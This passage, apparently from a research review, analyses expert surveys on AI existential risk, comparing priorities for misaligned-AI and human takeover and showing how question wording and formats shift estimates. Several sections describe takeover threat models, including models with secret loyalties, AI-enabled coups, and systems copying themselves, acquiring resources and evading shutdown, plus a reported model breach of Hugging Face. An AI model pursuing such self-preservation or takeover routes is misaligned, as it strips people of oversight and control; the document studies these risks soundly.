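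These readings can lead to very different answers. Suppose someone sees an 8% chance of extinction, a 12% chance that AI systems take charge and ignore human values, and a 15% chance that they take charge and respect those values. This person should answer 35% on the broad reading and 20% on the narrow one. Some of the gap between 14% and 50% may therefore come from the wording rather than from different expectations.

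Like the 2023 extinction question, this one combines extinction with disempowerment. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Shlegeris mostly agreed with fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction by that route.

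### Where respondents wanted more effort

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risks should put more or less resources into various areas. Respondents chose from five answers, which the organisers scored from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The post gives these averages:

| Area | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Human takeover with the help of AI | +0.78 |
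| "Better futures", or making the future go well beyond just surviving | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Respondents clearly favored more work on human takeover, with 43 of the 59 (73%) wanting more or much more effort. The average score for misaligned AI was close to neutral, at −0.14. It would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher.

Respondents' views on misaligned AI also varied with when they expected artificial general intelligence, which the organisers defined as AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who saw a 50% chance of it by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards less. The median year was 2033, so at least 30 of the 59 respondents were in the later group. If, hypothetically, 28 people averaged +0.25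 and the other 31 averaged −0.5, the overall mean would be −0.14.

One possible reason for the split is that people who expect general intelligence by 2030 think alignment researchers have very little time left, while those who expect it in 2038 think the existing researchers may have enough time. People who expected it earlier also tended to see a higher overall risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. With 59 respondents, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong in about one in eighteen surveys.

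*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a human takeover might happen. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could stage a coup without that cooperation. A head of state might have military systems trained to obey them personally instead of the law. A company might build secret loyalties into its models, which could pass them on to later models and eventually to those used by the armed forces. A country with far better hackers might take control of another country's military systems. Economic power could have a similar effect without a coup if governments came to depend on a few AI companies for most of their revenue and no longer needed citizens to work and pay taxes.

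### Why a priority is not a probability

How much good extra work on a scenario does depends on three things:

value of extra work = probability of the scenario × harm if it happens × share of the risk that the extra work removes

The third factor usually shrinks as more people work on a scenario, because the first researchers take the most promising projects. The most likely scenario can therefore be the one where an additional researcher would help least.

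Take an invented expert who thinks that a misaligned AI takeover and a human takeover would be equally bad, and that each doubling of the people working on either one cuts its probability by a tenth. The expert considers moving 40 people from the first to the second:

| | Misaligned AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 10% | 4% |
| People working on it now | 2,000 | 40 |
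| People after the move | 1,960 | 80 |
| Probability after the move | 10.03% | 3.6% |
| Priority score | −1 (less) | +2 (much more) |

The move lowers the combined probability by about 0.37 percentage points, so the expert should support it. The expert gives the lower score to the scenario that is two and a half times as likely. A second expert might give the same scores because they think human takeover is more likely, and nobody could distinguish the two experts by their scores alone.

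Respondents' comments suggest that many of them considered factors other than likelihood. One wrote that all the areas were extremely important and that their answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. Another wanted the community to spend less on bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, but thought those agencies couldn't be left to prevent authoritarian takeover because they were a likely source of it. A third wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

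80,000 Hours rates power-seeking AI as the most pressing problem in the world, but it also argues that human takeover needs much more effort because it knows of only a few dozen people working on it. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. That total covers all of those challenges, so it doesn't show exactly how many people work on misalignment, but the difference is large enough to explain the summit's scores without any change in what people think is likely. Many of the experts interviewed two years before the summit for *Big Picture AI Safety* also considered misaligned AI takeover the main threat, though the interviewer met more opposition to that view than expected.

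Whether a scenario is a good place for more work depends on how much the work would help, as well as on how neglected the scenario is. The invented expert assumed that a doubling would help equally in both cases, but nobody knows whether it would for human takeover. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and thinks most people should bear the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. The two kinds of work also overlap. Tests for hidden goals could reveal a model that is secretly loyal to its maker as well as one that seeks power for itself, and better security inside AI companies would make both kinds of takeover harder. A respondent who asked for more work on human takeover may have had in mind projects that would reduce both risks.

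The organisers also asked which of 14 fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The ranking reflects where respondents thought additional resources would help most, not whether they thought technical research matters. The word "resources" was also ambiguous. In memos for the summit, the guests broadly agreed that the field was short of talent, not money, and someone who thought technical research had enough money but too few good researchers could have answered either way.

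### The guest list and the reading list

The strongest criticism in the comments came from a commenter who said the guests were heavily selected for the views of a single cluster, centred on the effective altruism movement and the offices in Berkeley and Oxford where many of its AI researchers work. The commenter guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Prominent members had also written widely read memos in favour of work on human takeover, and the organisers had put these high on the reading list. In the commenter's view, this created an echo chamber, because the organisers chose guests who were inclined towards an idea, gave them arguments for it, polled them, and then presented the result as what the field's leaders believe.

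OllieRodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted parts of this. The event was about existential risk, so selecting for an interest in it was fair. Some talks and popular memos did emphasise human takeover, and some people answered after reading them. But the organisers highlighted memos only at first and soon began sorting them by guests' votes. Guests voted heavily for memos about the dangers of obedient AI, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer votes. OllieRodriguez also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

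The votes are reasonable evidence against the charge that the organisers pushed the idea on their guests, but they don't address the complaint about the guest list, since the voters were the same selected people. Comparing early answers with late ones would show whether the memos had much effect. Another commenter objected that several groups who care about existential risk fall outside the cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, and people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact. A guest replied that about half of the groups listed had decent representation at the summit. titotal added that people who expect general intelligence to be far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Inviting leaders therefore selects for people who expect it soon, as well as for people with high risk estimates. At this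 summit, that may also have raised the score for misaligned AI, because the people who expected general intelligence soon were the ones who wanted more work on it.

The first commenter also found the question about the margin ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing and asked for more work on nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. The minus sign in −0.14 therefore deserves little weight, because a few more respondents with a growing field in mind could have made the score positive. The gap of 0.92 points between human takeover and misaligned AI is more reliable, since each person presumably rated both areas with the same kind of budget in mind.

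The leading concern can change with who is polled. Adversarial misuse came first in the survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The survey's 111 respondents were American national security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and academics, and 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. But they were ranking threats to the United States, so the difference from the summit poll reflects the question as well as the respondents.

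Guests at the summit disagreed in February 2026 about how well alignment was going, and some believed that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models. They answered the poll before an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. OllieRodriguez later wrote that many people in AI safety responded to that incident. The same guests might now want more work on misalignment.

### Other polls from 2025 and 2026

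Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 survey's question with AI safety researchers in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent polls either measure priorities or compare much narrower scenarios. O’Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society each rate some of 105 areas of technical research, to find where an additional dollar would reduce risk most. An area could score well because it addresses a likely catastrophe or because a small grant would achieve a lot, so the ratings can't be turned into probabilities either.

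*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) included the statement that "at the margin" work on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a vast scale, is more important than work on existential risks. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a panel of 14 researchers responded privately to this and 13 other statements on an 11-point scale from disagreement to agreement. Respondents were told in a footnote to consider where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. When the poll opened to the public, one forum user instead discussed whether humanity's survival would be good for the universe, a question about overall importance. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, thought the statements so vague that the same person could strongly agree or strongly disagree depending on the definitions, and planned to give the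 results very little weight. Woodward accepted that the questions might need to be more specific, but said that extra detail could make the polls less accessible.

More detailed scenarios don't guarantee agreement, however. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gave participants five written scenarios, including one in which a chief executive relaxes safety standards under pressure and another in which a research director gives a promising safety programme lower priority. Participants rated each scenario on four dimensions, then ranked all five by how much risk to human control they add. Opinions about which was riskiest were highly mixed. Participants were also less confident in their rankings than in their separate ratings, although people who tested earlier versions had found ranking easier. The paper suggests that this is partly because a ranking combines many uncertain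 estimates. Clarke blamed vague concepts for problems in the 2020 survey, but they can't fully explain disagreement about scenarios as specific as one manager's decision.

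## What separates the worried from the unworried

Experts can read the same detailed scenario and still disagree about how dangerous it is, so part of the disagreement must come from their existing beliefs about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports that people who see AI as a controllable tool tend to worry less than people who expect it to act on its own drives. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate between worried and sceptical forecasters that hardly changed their estimates. The two groups disagreed most about catastrophes that AI systems cause by themselves and much less about misuse.

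### Nine statements about AI

Field, then a fellow in a Cambridge AI safety programme, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about a hundred PhD students, some of Field's contacts and other fellows from the programme.

To find out what divides experts, Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

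| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry staff (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AI systems may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
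| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

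Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements. The group made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111, but the published percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 answers better, which would mean eight safety researchers. Every mean in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, which points to seven raters. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship as Field. If one of the seven had answered one step higher, the group's mean would have risen by 0.14.

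The worried and unworried groups differ little on whether AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but far more on whether people could switch such systems off. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises were likewise more confident about containing failures than about preventing them.

The worried and the unworried also overlap. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and that it still deserves attention.

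### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field sorts the answers into two views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can turn it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the others and to want AGI sooner. In the second view, AI is an uncontrollable agent whose drives emerge by themselves, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

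These clusters group statements, though, not people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one answer may account for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Many respondents could hold a mixture of the two views, so the data don't show that experts fall into two camps.

The distinction still matters for ranking scenarios, because some catastrophes are possible only if AI behaves like an agent. Someone who accepts the whole tool view must consider the "Superintelligence" scenario and Christiano's scenario of influence-seeking systems nearly impossible. Misuse, war and human takeover remain possible because AI can contribute to all of them while doing exactly what it is told. Some of Field's respondents named such dangers when asked about misconceptions. One considered unethical corporations a more pressing risk than evil AI. Another expected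 harm to build up slowly through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more likely.

Few people are completely certain of either view, and even a small doubt can have a large effect on a scenario's share. Suppose an expert sees only a 20% chance that advanced AI will be agent-like. If it is, the expert sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and gives AI takeover 60% of that. If AI stays a tool, the chance of catastrophe is 2% and none of it comes from takeover. The total risk is:

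(0.20 × 10%) + (0.80 × 2%) = 3.6%

Takeover contributes 0.20 × 10% × 60% = 1.2%, a third of the total. So an expert who thinks AI will probably remain a tool could still give takeover a third of the probability in a survey like Clarke et al.'s.

### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain technical terms, including "instrumental convergence". Safety researchers use this term for the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and gain power. The idea is central to Carlsmith's argument.

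Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is actually the share who knew at least a fair amount about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the true share is higher if any of the 63% had heard of it too.

People may also know an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. About half of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so at least 14% agreed with something close to instrumental convergence but had at most heard of the term. Similarly, 43% were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", although most machine learning relies on it.

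Respondents who knew the safety terms were somewhat more worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the link is weak, and familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief that risks are overstated (r = −0.23).

The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 26 people, so 15% is about four. The group probably included the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed, because their mean score was 1.29. Without them, the figure would be four out of 19, or 21%.

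Even a strong correlation between knowledge of AI safety and worry wouldn't show that ignorance keeps people calm. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read the safety literature than people who find the worry silly. Those who apply for a safety fellowship are likely to be concerned before they learn the field's terms, and then to spend months among colleagues who share the concern. The same caution applies to the survey of 2,778 AI authors, in which those who had thought most about the subject were also more worried. A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their estimates change.

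### Attempts to change minds

Field tried a small version of this test by randomly assigning each respondent one of four readings. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. When respondents rated the nine statements again after reading, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the Wired article. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

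Field takes this as a sign that the two views are robust, but it is weak evidence. Each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading. Groups that small would reveal only a large effect.

Karger and colleagues reported that neither side persuaded the other in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and some readers thought the participants had not engaged deeply enough. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up with 22 people that gave the two sides a much better chance to persuade each other. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given human extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The organisers expected the 11 worried participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to give more than 10%. The organisers found the worried participants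 partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Since the organisers chose the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is.

Participants debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release rather than the sceptics' arguments.

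The sceptics could describe the case for worry well, instrumental convergence included, and still found it unconvincing. That is the strongest evidence against unfamiliarity as a complete explanation. Their understanding may have had gaps, however. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary lacked one of the other side's main arguments, that survival requires many things to go right. (Soares had made the same point about Carlsmith's premises.)

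People commonly keep their views in exercises of this kind, in which opponents study a question together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

People new to the subject seem to change their minds more easily. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both before and after. Most of the audience were not experts; about half worked outside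 academia and 15% were retired.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers arrived with estimates similar to everyone else's, though theirs should have been lower if, as Field suggests, unfamiliarity keeps people calm. This is weaker evidence against Field's explanation than it might be, because people chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and unworried newcomers probably stayed at home. The pattern of changes fits the idea that arguments move people the first time they hear them and rarely afterwards. But the audience answered immediately after a persuasive speech, there was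 no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted. The expert row represents only two people who changed their answers.

### Which catastrophes divide the two groups

Rosenberg and colleagues also collected separate forecasts for several outcomes, which makes their study more useful for ranking scenarios than one that asks only about the total risk. These are the medians for 2100:

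| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried | Worried ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |

The worried group thought AI was 24 times as likely to cause extinction on purpose as people were to cause it by misusing AI. The sceptics thought misuse was slightly more likely, though a difference of 0.01 percentage points among 11 people means little. They also gave a large fall in well-being through misuse twice the probability that the worried group did. So the sceptics' low estimates of extinction don't reflect a general confidence that AI will turn out well.

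Many sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool, with effects comparable to those of the internet, or to be an agent that people or other AI systems could control. They accepted that an AI system might develop dangerous goals, but saw no good reason to think such goals much more likely than the many harmless ones. They also argued that deception and violence use up resources and may not help a system achieve much. The worried participants replied that people control resources that would be useful for almost any goal, so a system could have a reason to remove people even if it didn't hate them.

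The difficulty of killing everyone explains only some of the gap. For an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among the unworried and 32% among the worried. Like the tournament's death counts, the study's definition of existential catastrophe leaves out some takeovers. It requires either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to see takeover as more likely relative to such a catastrophe.

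The medians also hide disagreement within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people on the same side differed about which AI dangers were most likely, and it wants future studies to look for schools of thought among them.

### What could narrow the gap by 2030

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%.

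Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| Chance of existential catastrophe | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the evaluators a 15% chance of finding the abilities and Yael gave them 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2%, so the expected gap is:

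(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points

The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the question removes 5.35% of it. They translate that into a remaining gap of 21.5 points. Either way, one of the best questions they could find would remove about one point from a gap of nearly 23.

Even that depends on giving weight to Blake's doubts. Weighted by Yael's own odds, Yael's two possible future estimates average (0.315 × 30.5%) + (0.685 × 19.4%) = 22.9%, which is the same as Yael's present estimate. This is true of any consistent forecaster, since someone who expects the evidence to lower their estimate should lower it now. Yael should therefore expect the gap to stay the same on average.

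The question doesn't resolve until the end of 2030. An OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face in 2026 is relevant but doesn't settle it, because evaluators would have to find all three abilities. Progress has been faster in mathematics. Sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group only 10%. AI systems have since produced hundreds of new results. But neither group thought solving such problems would matter much to the risk. If AI did so, the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe would be 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%, the same as their final estimates without that assumption.

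Participants also interpreted some events in opposite ways. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of world economic growth above 15% would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would mean a lower risk, in some cases because it would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI. The other four thought it would make no difference.

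Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from seeing people on its own side change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, had halved their estimates by 2030, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. (Christiano's warning in November 2026 suggests that he has not halved his so far.) Sceptics would learn most if the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. People probably assume that if those whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds, there must be good new evidence.

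### The next thousand years

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group. Sceptics also expected the last few tasks, especially physical ones, to take much longer. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

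Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, which added a halving of the human population and a severe fall in well-being to extinction:

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the rows don't add up.)

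The groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years when less extreme harms are included, and including those harms narrowed the gap more than extending the period beyond 2100 did. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Many participants emphasised how unsure they were about periods as long as a thousand years.

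### What counts as an extraordinary claim

Some of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants pointed to the many large mammals driven extinct by the arrival of humans, and thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

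One worried participant said the two groups start from different defaults. In this account, sceptics multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong before humanity dies out and get a low risk, while worried participants multiply the chances of everything that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low chance of survival, which means a high risk.

The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this came from their position rather than their temperament, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another commenter agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when a position requires them, and that safety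 researchers have more to lose than superforecasters by admitting a mistake. That is a fair reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show which step is false.

A third commenter asked whether worried people also trust long chains of argument on other subjects. If so, their trust reflects a general way of thinking, which might be right or wrong, but if they trust such arguments only about AI, it looks more like special pleading. The institute would like to study this question in other debates, and also whether people who trust such arguments tend to forecast accurately.

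## How the form of the question changes the answer

Worried and unworried experts would disagree even if everyone put the same question to them. In practice, survey organisers have asked very different questions about misaligned AI:

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the question covered | Harm threshold | Time span | Kind of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control | Existential catastrophe | No limit | Share, assuming an AI catastrophe has happened | Median total 50% |
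| Bensinger | 44 people working on long-term AI issues, 2021 | AI not doing what its deployers intended | A future "drastically less" valuable | No limit | Probability | Median 30% |
| Carlsmith's premises | Superforecasters, 2023 | Power-seeking AI disempowers humanity | Existential catastrophe | To 2070 | Probability | Median 1% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, 2023 | AI intentionally kills everyone | Human extinction | To 2100 | Probability | Medians 0.02% and 12% |
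| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI authors, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Probability | Median 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 researchers who wrote an answer, 2024 | Loss of control, existential risk or disempowerment | None | No limit | Main worry, in their own words | 4.0% to 8.4% of answers |
| Saeri and colleagues | Up to 125 AI risk specialists, 2025 | AI acting against ethical standards or human goals | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | To 2030 | Probability, with no new safeguards | Mean about 17% |
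| Summit poll | 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Takeover by misaligned AI | None | No limit | More or less effort, from −2 to +2 | Mean −0.14 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel isn't in the table because it gave estimates for AI catastrophes in general, with no separate figure for misalignment.

### No common scale

Five of the eight results are probabilities that something will happen. The other three are a conditional share, a count of worries and a priority score. Even the five probabilities each concern a different harm, and their deadlines range from 2030 to no deadline.

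One person with settled beliefs could give very different answers to these questions without contradicting themselves. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, and attributes half of that risk to misaligned systems, would answer 50% in the 2020 survey. They might also give 6% for a takeover by 2070, 2% for deliberate extinction by 2100, and 17% for a misaligned system doing $100 billion of damage by 2030. If deepfakes bothered them most at work, they would add nothing to the 2024 count, and they might want fewer new people working on misalignment because thousands already do.

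Converting one figure into another requires knowing other beliefs of the respondents, which nobody collected. To get from the Delphi panel's 17% to a probability of existential catastrophe, for example, a reader would have to know what fraction of the disasters the panellists imagined would permanently end human control. A commenter on Clarke and colleagues' survey, who keeps a database of existential risk estimates, sensibly entered the survey's six medians in a separate section for conditional estimates. Another comment, on the forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results*, compares Bensinger's results with similar figures from elsewhere but warns that most such estimates aren't directly comparable because people define the risk differently.

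### Partition dependence

The list of options can also change the answers, even if the underlying event stays the same. Someone who knows nothing about *K* possible events, exactly one of which will happen, has no reason to favour any of them and might give each a probability of 1/*K*. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people lean towards this even split even when they have relevant knowledge. Fox and Clemen suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and don't adjust them enough. They call the result partition dependence because the answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities.

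An older experiment shows how large such effects can be. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate how often various problems stop a car from starting. One group saw a diagram with six named causes and an entry for "all other problems", which they gave an average of 7.8%. Another group saw a diagram without three of the causes: the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three and "all other problems" a total of 46.8%, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about that much, but they gave it 14%. People also thought a cause was more important when the diagram split it into two branches.

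*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later paper on reducing the bias, treats a stated probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an even split. In a simple version, with *w* as the weight on the even split:

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 1/*K*

The 2020 survey of safety researchers had six options, so an even split would give each one 16.7%. The mean for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%. An even split would also give the three misalignment scenarios half of the total, which is what the median respondent gave them. Respondents with no opinion could therefore have produced similar figures by splitting the total evenly.

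Most respondents seem to have had opinions about which scenarios were more likely. An even split would have put every scenario above 10%, but 64% of respondents gave at least three options 10% or less. Each scenario also received an answer of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The means are close to an even split largely because respondents favoured different scenarios and their answers average out.

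A weaker pull towards equal shares could still have affected the results, and the formula gives a rough limit on its strength. Even a person who believes a scenario is impossible will state *w*/6 for it. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, which they could only do if *w* was no more than 30%. (This assumes that they started from all six options. Someone who crossed out one scenario and then split the probability evenly among the other five would also satisfy the test.)

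A weight of 30% is enough to change the ranking's message. Take a respondent who truly believes that misalignment deserves 40%, and that war, misuse and everything else deserve 20% each. The table shows what they would state if the form listed misalignment once, for a total of four options, and if it listed three misalignment scenarios, for a total of six:

| | Belief | Misalignment listed once | Misalignment listed as three scenarios |
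|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, in total | 40% | 35.5% | 43% |
| War | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Misuse | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Other | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |

In the last column, the misalignment total is (0.7 × 40%) + (0.3 × 3/6) = 28% + 15% = 43%. Splitting misalignment into three entries raises its total by 7.5 percentage points, even though beliefs haven't changed. If the same thing happened in 2020, a single entry for misalignment might have had a median in the low forties instead of the 50% total, but it would still have come first by a wide margin.

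The car experiment also suggests that respondents give too little weight to scenarios a list leaves out. The 2020 survey had no separate entry for human takeover, and neither the 2023 list of eleven concerns nor the Delphi study had one for war between states. A respondent who hadn't thought of an omitted scenario would have put too little under "other", if the form had that option. The safety researchers' catch-all already had the highest median, at 20%, and this bias gives some reason to think it should have been higher.

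Experts are probably less prone to partition dependence than the public, but they are not immune. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox (2005) reports a similar pattern in how people divide money or choose what to consume, and the effect was weaker among those with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. The 2020 respondents knew the scenarios well, but their median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 6. Letting them give a range instead of a single number might not remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's lower and upper estimates also depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

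### Percentages and odds

The format in which people state a small probability can affect their answers far more than the list of options does. For research on the 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, the graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds. The examples included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the blank in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is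 1 in 50, the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of:

30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000

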